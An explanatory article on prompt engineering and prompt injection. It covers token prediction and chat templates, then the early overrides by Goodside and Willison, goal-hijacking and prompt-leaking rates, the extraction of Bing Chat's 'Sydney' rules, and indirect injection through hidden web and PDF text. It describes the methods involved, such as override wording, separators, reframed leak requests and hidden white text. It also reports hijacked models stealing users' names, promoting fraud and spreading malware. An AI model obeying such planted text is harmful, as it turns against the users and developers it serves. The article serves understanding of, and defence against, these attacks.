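# Prompt engineering, prompt injection and indirect instruction: how text in the prompt steers a language model toward hidden instructions

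## How a prompt directs an instruction-tuned model

A large language model is a program that continues text. People direct it through its prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, whoever wrote it. In a chat product, the developer usually supplies standing instructions (the system prompt, which users normally do not see), the user adds a request, and the software may add web pages, files or emails.

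Prompt engineering means choosing the wording, order, examples and format of a prompt to get the desired output. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes it as "deliberately structuring inputs" so that the output is useful, accurate and of the right scope. In prompt injection, someone who controls only a less trusted part of the prompt, such as a web page the model will read, uses the same methods to get the model to follow that part instead of a more trusted instruction. Both practices depend on the model receiving everything as one sequence.

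### From continuing text to carrying out requests

The units of the sequence are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, and a whole answer comes about in this way. During the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters θ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over a large corpus of text, as *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) sets out:

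$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token, whether or not that token helps answer a question. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell recall in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that in the GPT-3 era (2020), a user who sent "What is 1+1?" might get back "What is 2+2?", a reasonable continuation of a list of sums. Users got around this by writing the prompt as a dialogue script, with one label for the user and another for an assistant. The pretraining data contained such scripts, in which an answer generally follows the assistant's label.

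In instruction tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on requests paired with good responses, adjusting its parameters so that a helpful response becomes the likely continuation of a request. Formatting tokens mark where the instruction ends and the response begins, which determines which tokens the loss covers. Tuning seems to change the model less than its effect on behavior suggests. Lin and colleagues (2024), as reviewed in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), compared the probabilities that models assigned to tokens before and after tuning. Most of the shifts were in stylistic tokens, such as discourse markers and transitional words, while the knowledge in the answers came from the pretrained model.

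With ChatGPT in 2022, role tags replaced the labels that people had typed. These tags are special markers that software inserts and users cannot write themselves. A chat template is the rule for inserting them. It puts each message between the markers for its role (system, user, assistant, tool output, and in some models the model's own reasoning), joins the messages into a single string, and ends with the marker that opens the assistant's part. The model then continues from there. If a user types the characters of a tag, the provider's software can break them up into ordinary tokens so that the model does not receive the real marker.

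Each tag is supposed to change how the model treats the text after it. The model should treat user text as a request to carry out and tool text as outside data, ignoring any instructions in it. Ye and colleagues point out that nobody planned this as a system. The tool tag, for example, first marked the results of simple function calls and later came to mark nearly everything fetched by an agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or email over several steps. Developers have since trained models to rank the tags by authority. But a tag is still only a token in the prompt, and its effect on the model depends on training.

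### Attention, and what a model heeds

The calculation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one is attention. At each position the model derives three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, one attention calculation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

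where d, the head dimension, is the length of each query and key. To update one position, the model multiplies that position's query with the key of every token up to and including it. Each product is a score, large where query and key point in the same direction. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing merely because the lists are long. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights, and the output is the sum of the value lists, each multiplied by its weight. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output consists mostly of the value of the token that scored 2.

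Each layer of a model runs many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. In models that generate text, a position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token, so it handles a sentence from the system prompt and one from a fetched web page in the same way. A role tag can still make a difference because it also has a key and a value. Later positions can attend to it, and training can teach the model to carry information about the tag forward through the layers. Research on role confusion tests whether this information outweighs how the text itself sounds.

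In ordinary speech, a model "pays attention" to an instruction when the instruction affects the answer. Attention weights measure something narrower. A heavily weighted token may have a value that contributes little, and a token with a small direct weight may still affect the answer through intermediate positions that have already taken in its information. Some heavy weights have little to do with content and routinely fall on the first word of a sentence or the word just before. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports "attention scores" computed by feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. These scores measure influence, so they are closer to the ordinary sense of attention than to attention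 weights.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined how instruction tuning changes a model's attention weights. It compared LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, with two models that other groups had tuned from it. Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples generated by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The researchers gave all three models the same sentences from English science articles, averaged the attention weights over the heads, and measured how much the resulting distributions differed. (The paper calls its measure Jensen–Shannon divergence, but its formula is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences.) The baseline was the difference between two nearly identical versions of Vicuna. On plain sentences, tuning changed the weights by less than this baseline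 in every comparison except the one between the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and its LLaMA original.

Gao and colleagues then put an instruction before each sentence, asking for a German translation or a paraphrase, and measured how the attention weights within the sentence changed. The weights shifted in all three models, most clearly in the early layers, so pretraining alone had produced some sensitivity to instructions. In the deeper layers, the shift faded in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. A control prefix of five random words did not have this effect. Because the last layers are closest to the choice of the next token, Gao and colleagues suggest that tuning helps the model fit its output to the instruction. The models are now small and old, and the experiment does not establish that the difference in processing causes the better answers. Later researchers have used finer tools to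 measure how attention shifts during an attack.

### The means of prompt engineering

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, observes that the systems are "being cajoled, not programmed", and that details of a prompt can matter greatly for no obvious reason. The main techniques act on different parts of the process, and the evidence for some has held up better over time than the evidence for others.

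Stating the task clearly narrows the range of plausible continuations, though how much this matters depends on how open the task is. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) reports that a simplified task definition significantly lowered Alpaca's results on text generation but not on classification. The task also includes the required form of the answer. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 doctoral-level science questions, asking each one 100 times under every prompt wording. Deleting the line that prescribed the form of the answer cut the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1. The difference disappeared when 51 right answers out of 100 were enough for a question to count as correct. The line therefore made the models more consistent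 but did not increase the number of questions they got right most of the time.

The same experiment compared "please" with "I order you". Switching from the first to the second changed GPT-4o's score by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, but the effects cancelled out over the whole set. GPT-4o mini did slightly better with "please", but only at the 51 percent threshold. Comparing two wordings on a single question therefore tells a user very little about which one works better in general.

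Few-shot prompting puts examples in the prompt to give the model a pattern to continue. The examples convey format at least as much as content. Su and colleagues review earlier work in which models benefited even from examples with irrelevant content. A request for reasoning steps works differently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how a model asked to explain its reasoning is likely to open with a phrase about breaking the problem down, after which next-token prediction produces the steps. Each written step becomes part of the text that the model continues from. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, the number of layers limits how much a model can compute for a single token, and the written steps extend the computation beyond that limit. The survey reports large gains on tasks that need several steps, such as symbolic manipulation,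 but it also cites a study of block-stacking puzzles in which worked examples helped only when they closely resembled the test problems.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) asked in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* whether examples and reasoning requests still help newer models. They had six models write Python functions and ran the results against tests, with 195 functions left after exclusions. The table shows how many more or fewer functions passed than with a bare request, averaged over three runs. "Contrasting examples" means a request for reasoning together with two correct and two deliberately wrong worked examples.

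| Model | Two examples | Request for reasoning | Contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +10.2% | −1.2% | +8.2% |
| GPT-4o | +2.8% | −2.0% | +9.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | −5.5% | −3.2% | −5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.4% | −1.3% | +6.4% |
| Mistral 7B | +11.0% | +10.0% | +6.6% |
| Mistral Large | +11.8% | −3.8% | +12.2% |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently from version to version in each model family, and that newer GPT models have absorbed much of what structured prompts used to supply. The gain from plain examples shrank from about eight additional functions to about two, which fits this conclusion, but GPT-4o gained slightly more from contrasting examples than its predecessor did. The counts are also small. A bare request solved around 70 to 85 functions, so a difference of one function moves a percentage by over a point, and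 the paper offers descriptive statistics without significance tests. The best-supported finding is that a bare request for reasoning did not help with code in five of the six models. The request is even less useful for models trained to reason before they answer. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues that the paper cites, one such model, o1-mini, often did as well or better with a plain instruction.

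Assigning a role ("you are an expert in biology") shifts the continuation towards the way such a person writes. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with verifiable answers. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Giving the model irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. This figure uses the worst result in a whole group of names or colours, so it doesn't show the typical effect.

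On open-ended questions, giving the model an expert role mostly changes the style of its answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 questions with and without expert roles. On a five-point scale, the paper's best method of choosing a role raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over six qualities hardly changed (4.39 without a role, 4.38 with one). Roles did somewhat better on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation. The gain in depth is somewhat doubtful, because another language model gave all the grades, automatic graders are known to favour longer answers, and the answers with these roles were longer.

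The choice of delimiter, the character that separates one part of a prompt from another, can greatly change a model's accuracy. Su and colleagues varied only the single character between examples, over 30 choices, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 34 to 52 percent, Gemma-2-9B from 31 to 60 and Qwen2.5-7B from 42 to 65. GPT-4o ranged from 33 to 79, but most of that spread comes from the question mark and the colon; with the other 28 characters it stayed between 61 and 79. On another test, ARC-challenge, the small models' spreads were between 2 and 10 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Adding a line to the prompt that names the delimiter helped in every case they tried, and raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 50 to 64 percent. Part of the problem, then, was that the model had no clear sign of where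 one piece of text ended and the next began, a weakness that injection also exploits.

Lu and colleagues (2022) found that reordering the same examples in a prompt could change accuracy a lot, and that the best order for one model often failed on another. Bertsch and colleagues (2024) found that order matters less when a prompt contains hundreds of examples.

These 2025 and 2026 tests measured answers only from models released in 2024 or earlier. The results give more support to a few modest habits (stating the task and the form of the answer, marking the boundaries, and testing on more than one question) than to any particular formula.

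### A worksheet to translate

Suppose a teacher asks a model to translate a geography worksheet into German, and the worksheet contains the sentence "Name the three longest rivers in Europe." The software fetches the file, and the chat template assembles the prompt. The prompt begins with a marker that opens the system text, followed by the developer's instruction to help teachers with their materials. A marker for user text and the teacher's request come next, followed by a marker for tool text and the worksheet, including the sentence about rivers. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's part, where the model must produce a token.

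At least two continuations are now plausible. The model could treat the sentence as data and translate it as "Nenne die drei längsten Flüsse Europas.", or treat it as a command and answer with the Volga, the Danube and the Ural. The sentence has the same tokens either way. The teacher's request, the tool marker and the surrounding worksheet favour translating it. Its grammar and its place near the end of the prompt favour answering it, as does the very large number of training examples in which a response carries out the imperative just before it. The model does not have to decide explicitly between the two readings, because all of these cues affect the probabilities it computes for the next token.

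Small changes to the prompt can affect whether a model treats a sentence as an instruction. If the teacher pastes the worksheet into the chat window instead of attaching it, no role tag separates it from the teacher's request, because both are user text. Quotation marks or lines marking where the worksheet begins and ends would partly replace the missing tag. If the teacher deletes the worksheet and types the same sentence as a request, the model should answer it. So a model cannot learn a rule to ignore all imperatives, or even all imperatives in documents, because a user may ask it to complete the worksheet.

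Nobody in this example means any harm, but the sentence becomes a prompt injection when somebody places it there to get the model to follow it against the wishes of the person it is working for. Ye and colleagues define the result as low-privilege text gaining the authority of a higher-privilege role. In a *direct injection*, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation, typically to override the developer's system prompt. In an *indirect injection*, the attacker plants the text in a page, file, email or tool result that the model will read on behalf of somebody else. In a translation task, the injection spoils a worksheet, but an agent with access to email or a command line may carry out the planted instruction as an action.

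*Indirection* is a wider term for giving a model an instruction without stating it directly in the request. The instruction may be in content that the model will read, as in an indirect injection, or it may be implied by a task. For example, a request to finish a half-written recipe implies an instruction to list the missing ingredients. *Hidden instruction* can mean the developer's system prompt, which is hidden from the user, who may try to override it or get the model to reveal it (*prompt leaking*). It can also mean a command that an attacker has concealed in a document, for instance in white text on a white page, which software can extract but a human reader can't see.

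Researchers usually report the strength of an attack, or the weakness of a defence, as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate depends on what counts as success and on who is attacking. If a defence happens to cover a fixed list of old attacks, that list gives a lower rate than an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker adjusts to the defence. A rate per attempt also understates the danger from somebody who can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 10 percent, 20 attempts give about an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

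## The first prompt injections: overriding and exposing the system prompt

In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted experiments on Twitter showing how to attack GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, through the text it was given to process. His prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, but the text told it to ignore that request and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning before the text, telling the model that the text might contain directions meant to trick it and that it must still translate them.

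Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and argued that this was a security problem. Companies were already selling software built on GPT-3, and, like Goodside, they made their prompts by joining a fixed instruction and the customer's text into one string. Anyone who supplied the text could therefore try to replace the instruction. Willison also got GPT-3 to reveal the instruction. Because he had written the prompt himself, he could check that GPT-3 had printed the prompt's first line word for word. GPT-3 then translated his injected order into Spanish, so it had followed the attacker and, in part, the developer.

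Others had described the problem that spring. The security company Preamble found it in tasks where GPT-3 sorted texts into categories, and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and the report stayed private until 22 September. The name "prompt injection" is also older than Willison's post. Willison (2025) credits it to the Twitter user @himbodhisattva, who asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 were open to such an attack and whether it could make the model repeat its original instruction.

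A survey, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), describes a 2022 experiment that tested four models on text classification, using 40 adversarial examples for each. All four were susceptible, but only GPT-3 was the kind of model that people direct with instructions. The others (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) are smaller models that developers usually train to assign labels, and an odd sentence in the input may have caused errors without being followed as an instruction.

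The first public victim was a Twitter bot that the recruitment startup remoteli.io released on 15 September to answer tweets about remote work using GPT-3. Users soon got it to accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer, an unidentified murderer, and to threaten to overthrow the president. It also told one user that its instructions were to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The attackers didn't need to program, and they could copy tweets that had worked for others.

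### The comparison with SQL injection

The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers have known since the 1990s. SQL is the language in which software sends commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its programmer builds each command by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever the visitor types. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then some SQL of his own. The database carries out the addition as a command and may, for instance, delete the table of customers. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the name belongs:

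```sql
select * from users where username = ?
```

The program sends the name separately. Whatever characters it contains, the database only ever searches for it.

SQL injection and prompt injection come from the same design error, in which a developer joins trusted instructions to untrusted data and the data ends up working as an instruction. SQL has a formal grammar that determines where a name ends and a command begins, so a programmer can identify the exact character that caused the problem and prevent it from doing so again. A prompt has no such rule. An order to abandon the translation is a valid English sentence, and so is the text the user wants translated. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) quotes a programmer known as glyph, who made this point within days of Goodside's posts. Glyph argued that the SQL remedies correct syntax errors, but a prompt injection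 contains no error to correct.

Goodside's own attempted fix illustrates the difference. He put the text to be translated in quotation marks, in a format that programs use to exchange data, and GPT-3 translated the hostile sentence correctly. Brian Mastenbrook then got past the quotation marks with text that imitated a finished translation and then made a new request. A properly escaped quotation mark cannot close the string in a database, but in a prompt it is only one cue, and other cues can outweigh it.

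Willison at first hoped for something like a parameterised query, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one of OpenAI's editing models already had two such fields, and that it still followed instructions placed in the data field. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement with the language model designs of the time. The role tags in later chat models come close to what he had asked for, but their effect depends on training.

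In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C warns against comparing the two attacks. He worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix. He would rather treat the model as a "confused deputy", the standard term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" because it only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

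A model may still learn to distinguish instructions from data even though its architecture does not separate them, and David C himself lists training models to prioritize instructions over data among the current lines of research. But a learned distinction is not guaranteed to hold. Willison made the same point in 2022 with a hypothetical protection against SQL injection that worked in 99 percent of cases, where someone would eventually find an input that got through. He added that developers who move to a new version of the model have to retest every precaution, since the new version may interpret the same prompt differently.

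A second model that checks the first one's work for injection has the same weakness, because it also reads the attacker's text. In an example by Marco Buono, the hostile text included an instruction for the detector to report that nothing had happened, and the detector did so. Lists of forbidden phrases are no more effective, as David C notes, because an attacker can reword an order in many ways.

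### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking, measured

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured attacks that had previously been described in anecdotes. They distinguished prompt leaking from *goal hijacking*, in which the attacker gets the model to print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. The Twitter users had mixed the two aims. Perez and Ribeiro used 35 prompts from OpenAI's examples page as test applications and wrote a program, PromptInject, that assembled attacks from interchangeable parts: an instruction to ignore the preceding text, a row of characters to separate the instruction from that text, and the phrase to print.

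Three wordings of the order gave hijacking rates between 36 and 44 percent. Other changes mattered more, as the table shows.

| What varied | Setting | Rate of goal hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Separating characters | none | 43.6% |
| | 4 | 52.2% |
| | 10 | 58.6% |
| | 20 | 56.4% |
| Phrase to print | a harmless phrase | 70.0% |
| | "I hate humans" | 58.6% |
| | "Kill all humans" | 49.3% |
| GPT-3 version | text-ada-001 | 13.8% |
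| | text-babbage-001 | 29.5% |
| | text-curie-001 | 23.8% |
| | text-davinci-001 | 30.5% |
| | text-davinci-002 | 58.6% |

The separating characters helped the attacker for much the same reason delimiters help an honest user. The model was also somewhat less likely to print a violent phrase than a harmless one, so testing only violent phrases would underestimate how easily an attacker can take over the task.

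The newest and most capable version, text-davinci-002, was also the easiest to hijack, and Perez and Ribeiro took this as a sign that the problem might grow as models improved. A less worrying explanation fits the results equally well. An injection is an instruction, so a model that is bad at following instructions will often fail to follow the attacker's too. The trend is also not consistent, since curie resisted injection better than the smaller babbage, and five versions of one model are weak evidence for a forecast.

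Prompt leaking was harder. A plain order to print the prompt worked in 2.9 percent of cases, or one application out of 35. Presenting the request as a different, routine language task raised the rate to 12.1 percent, and adding one word raised it to 23.6 percent, or about eight applications. These numbers are small, but the direction is clear, and this is the paper's most useful result for understanding indirection.

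The abstract stresses that "low-aptitude, but sufficiently ill-intentioned agents" could exploit GPT-3's randomness, since an attack that fails once may succeed when sent again. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* summarises an experiment from the following year that used a fixed list of five handwritten requests and extracted prompts in over 60 percent of cases from every model tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newer models did not necessarily leak more readily. Five independent attempts, each with a 23.6 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once in about 74 percent of cases, so a study that lets the attacker use the whole list will get a much higher figure than one that counts single attempts.

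All of these rates come from the GPT-3 versions of 2022, which received the developer's instruction and the user's text without role tags and had not been trained to prefer one to the other. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports work from 2022, notes that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback but that developers had not yet used the method against prompt injection. The paper also describes running PromptInject on other models and trying to prevent the attacks by further training. Developers have since introduced role tags and trained models to rank instructions by source, so the 2022 rates are a poor guide to how often a simple order succeeds against a current model. They still show which features of an attack made a difference when only the text itself indicated which instruction to follow.

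### How users exposed Bing Chat's instructions

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine. A day later Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, used a direct injection to make it print its system prompt. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* notes that the blogger Shawn Wang had already used the same method to expose the prompts of Notion AI, a commercial writing assistant. But Bing Chat was a far more prominent target, and its prompt contained an explicit secrecy rule.

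Willison (2023) quotes from the text, which called the chatbot Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. It told Sydney to identify itself as Bing Search and not to write jokes, poems or other creative pieces for influential politicians, activists or heads of state. It also told Sydney to decline if a user asked for the rules or tried to change them, because they were "confidential and permanent", but Liu obtained them anyway.

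A language model asked for its instructions can produce a plausible list whether or not it has any, because such a list is a likely continuation of the request. In Willison's translation test the attacker knew the original prompt, but Liu had no original to compare his text with. The first check came on 9 February, when another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained matching rules by a different approach, posing as an OpenAI developer. An invented list would probably have come out differently the second time, so the match was good evidence that the rules were genuine. It was not conclusive, because Bing Chat could search the web and might have found the text Liu had already published there.

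Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that the rules were genuine and, as BGR relayed, "part of an evolving list of controls". She explained that Sydney was the internal code name of an earlier chat experiment. She did not confirm every word of the published version, and since Microsoft keeps changing the prompt, a different one may be in use by the time anyone checks.

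### Why a rule of secrecy does not keep a prompt secret

A system prompt can guide a model only if the model can draw on it while writing the answer, so it stays in the context, the sequence the model processes for each new token, throughout the conversation. A rule against revealing the prompt, such as Sydney's, is another sentence in the same context. It makes a refusal the likely response to a request for the rules, but the model can still access their text.

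A rule against revealing the system prompt applies only when the model recognizes a request as asking for that. An outright request to see the instructions gives the model clear cues to refuse. If the request looks like an ordinary task on a text, the cues favor doing the task, and the model may use the confidential passage as its material, with nothing resembling a disclosure until the passage appears in the output. In this form of indirection, the reframed task implies the instruction to reveal the prompt.

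The rise from 2.9 to 23.6 percent in Perez and Ribeiro's experiment is evidence for this mechanism, though not a full test of it. Their prompts came from a page of sample applications, such as one for correcting grammar, and there is no particular reason for such prompts to include a secrecy rule. The experiment indicates that the framing of a request affects whether a model repeats its prompt, but it doesn't measure how often a new framing defeats an explicit prohibition.

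A model's answers can reveal some information about its instructions even if it never repeats a word of them. For example, a shop's sales chatbot may be allowed to give discounts of up to 15 percent but told not to mention the limit. A customer who keeps haggling will see the offers stop at 15 percent and learn the limit, even though the chatbot has followed its rule. Better training against leaks would not prevent this, because an instruction that affects the answers can be at least partly inferred from them.

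In 2022 Willison expected that a carefully written prompt might become a startup's most valuable secret. Some of the largest developers have since published their system prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI did so for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, made system prompt leakage a separate entry in the 2025 edition of its list of risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control.

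The advice is easy to follow for passwords and access keys, which the model does not need to read. It is harder to follow for business rules, because the model may need them to do its job, and an attacker who has read them can plan his next attempt around them. For these rules, the advice agrees with that of David C, who wants ordinary software, rather than the model, to limit what a system can do. The shop can tell its chatbot about the 15 percent, but the checkout program should reject any larger discount. Then a customer who extracts the prompt learns the limit, but even overriding the prompt will not get him a larger discount.

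## Instructions planted in the pages and files an AI system reads

Riley Goodside and Kevin Liu typed their injections into their own sessions and got the answers themselves. By early 2023, developers were connecting language models to search engines, email and documents, so a model could receive text from someone outside the conversation. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) called planting instructions in such text "indirect prompt injection" and gave the first systematic account of the attack.

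The attacker in their threat model has no access to the victim's account or conversation, so he puts an instruction somewhere the victim's AI system is likely to look, such as a web page. Later the victim asks an ordinary question, and the application fetches the page and adds its text to the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, it acts inside the victim's session, where it may be able to read the victim's email or use tools. The attacker can then use the model to send out the victim's data, for example in a web request, or to give the victim a false answer that the victim trusts.

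Besides planting instructions in web pages, an attacker can email them to an assistant that processes incoming mail, put them in the comments of a software package that a programmer will import, or persuade users to paste them into a chat. The first instruction can be short, because it may direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

Retrieval makes this possible because the application copies the stranger's text into the prompt. Attackers used to need a prompt they could write in themselves, but now anyone who can publish a page or send an email may be able to write part of somebody else's prompt, and the model acts on it with that person's permissions. David C describes this as a "confused deputy" problem. Early defences also missed instructions in retrieved text. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known kind of request to drop its restrictions, but Greshake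 and colleagues found that the same kind of text got through when it came from a page.

### What the 2023 experiments showed

Greshake and colleagues built a mock chat application on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. Its tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email and storing notes all returned content the researchers had prepared. They also attacked two real products, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. The table gives examples of the six kinds of harm they demonstrated.

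| Harm | System | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | Mock application, Bing Chat | Drew the user's name out in conversation and put it into a link |
| Fraud | Bing Chat | Announced that the user had won a gift card and had to verify an account |
| Malware | Bing Chat | Recommended malicious links |
| | Mock application | Emailed the planted instruction to the user's contacts |
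| Intrusion | Mock application | Fetched new orders from the attacker's (simulated) server; saved the instruction in its notes and followed it again in a later session |
| | GitHub Copilot | Suggested code that the attacker had influenced |
| Manipulated answers | Bing Chat | Summarised search results wrongly and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
| Loss of service | Bing Chat | Worked on pointless background tasks until the request timed out |

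In the test of information theft, a researcher played a journalist asking Bing Chat about the weather. Bing Chat asked about his plans, then his work, then whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had the name, it offered him a link to a supposedly exclusive community, with his name encoded in the address. The planted instruction contained only the goal and a warning not to arouse suspicion. The model came up with the questions and the pretext, so an attacker would not need to script the conversation.

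Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but reported no success rates, though they mention that their instructions often worked on the first draft, spelling mistakes included. To avoid harming anyone, they tested Bing Chat on files on their own computers, opening each file in the browser and asking about it in the sidebar. A real attacker would also have to get a victim to open the page. Against GitHub Copilot, the effect weakened considerably when they embedded the planted text in a larger program. They told OpenAI and Microsoft about their results before publishing. Other researchers have since measured success rates by having people attack current agents.

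### What a person sees and what a model reads

The web pages in the Bing Chat tests looked normal because the instructions were in comments, which browsers do not display. A web page also contains rules for displaying its text, and these can hide a sentence by making it too small to read, giving it the colour of the background or moving it off the screen. Software that prepares the page for a language model often extracts the text and discards the rules, so the hidden sentence then looks like any other. Metadata, which describes the page to search engines, may also reach the model. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists tiny text, nearly transparent text, comments and metadata among the ways attackers hide instructions.

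A PDF allows the same discrepancy because it stores directions for drawing a page separately from the text that software can extract. People need the extractable text to search a document, copy from it or listen to it with a screen reader, but it may not match what is on the page.

Hiding text in web pages is older than language models. According to Search Engine Journal, website owners were putting white text on white pages 25 years ago to rank higher in search results. A search engine could only count those words as keywords, but a language model may follow them as instructions. People now also hide text in academic papers so that reviewers won't see it, hoping that an AI system will read it.

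Hiding an instruction keeps the user, and perhaps the site's owner, from noticing it, but doesn't make it more persuasive to the model. The extracted text has the same tokens whether it was white or black on the page, and a visible instruction in the comments under a long article may work just as well if the user never reads that far. Removing hidden text before the model reads a page is therefore a sensible but incomplete precaution, and it may also remove descriptions meant for blind readers. A model that works from a picture of the page would miss text that isn't drawn, but it would still read the visible comment.

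### A sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this discrepancy with a harmless document. He and his collaborators made two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Each showed five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second file also had extra material in its extractable text, including this problem, numbered 6:

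$$t^2 - 11t + 24 = 0$$

They gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet, including the optional challenge if possible. With the first file, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the second, both also factored the sixth equation into (t − 3)(t − 8) = 0 and gave the correct roots, 3 and 8.

Both assistants disclosed what they had done. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex said that the problem was not part of the visible quiz, and that it was treating notes addressed to AI systems as content, not instructions.

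The other hidden additions had no visible effect. They included a request for the assistant to identify its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. The hidden text also reversed the order of two visible questions, but the assistants kept the printed order.

Howard argues that the hidden text enlarged the job. He had authorised an answer sheet for the quiz, and a student would see five problems on the page. On his view, the person who prepared the file, not the user, decided how much work the assistants did.

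The assistants' reading is easier to defend than this suggests. Howard asked for the answers to a quiz and did not limit the request to the visible problems. If a formatting error had hidden a real question, leaving it out would have made the answer sheet incomplete. Both assistants also mentioned the discrepancy, so Howard could cross out the extra answer. It is hard to call this disobedience when they broke none of Howard's instructions. Solving the five printed problems and asking about the sixth would have been more cautious, but the extra answer did almost no harm.

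When a user asks an AI system to complete a quiz or follow a manual, the document defines part of the task, as it did with the geography worksheet. An attacker can exploit this by adding text that looks like another question or step. In the quiz, the added text led the system to write an unneeded equation, but in a software manual it could lead the system to make a payment.

The experiment is very small, with one run for each assistant and file, or four answer sheets in all. It also doesn't show exactly why the assistants treated the additions differently. They ignored the request for their identity even though it was labelled as part (c) of problem 3, so looking like a quiz question was not enough to get an answer. But the request was addressed to an AI system and unrelated to algebra, and either feature could have led them to ignore it.

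### How common planted instructions are

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. Researchers searched for typical phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's model Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, then reviewed the results by hand.

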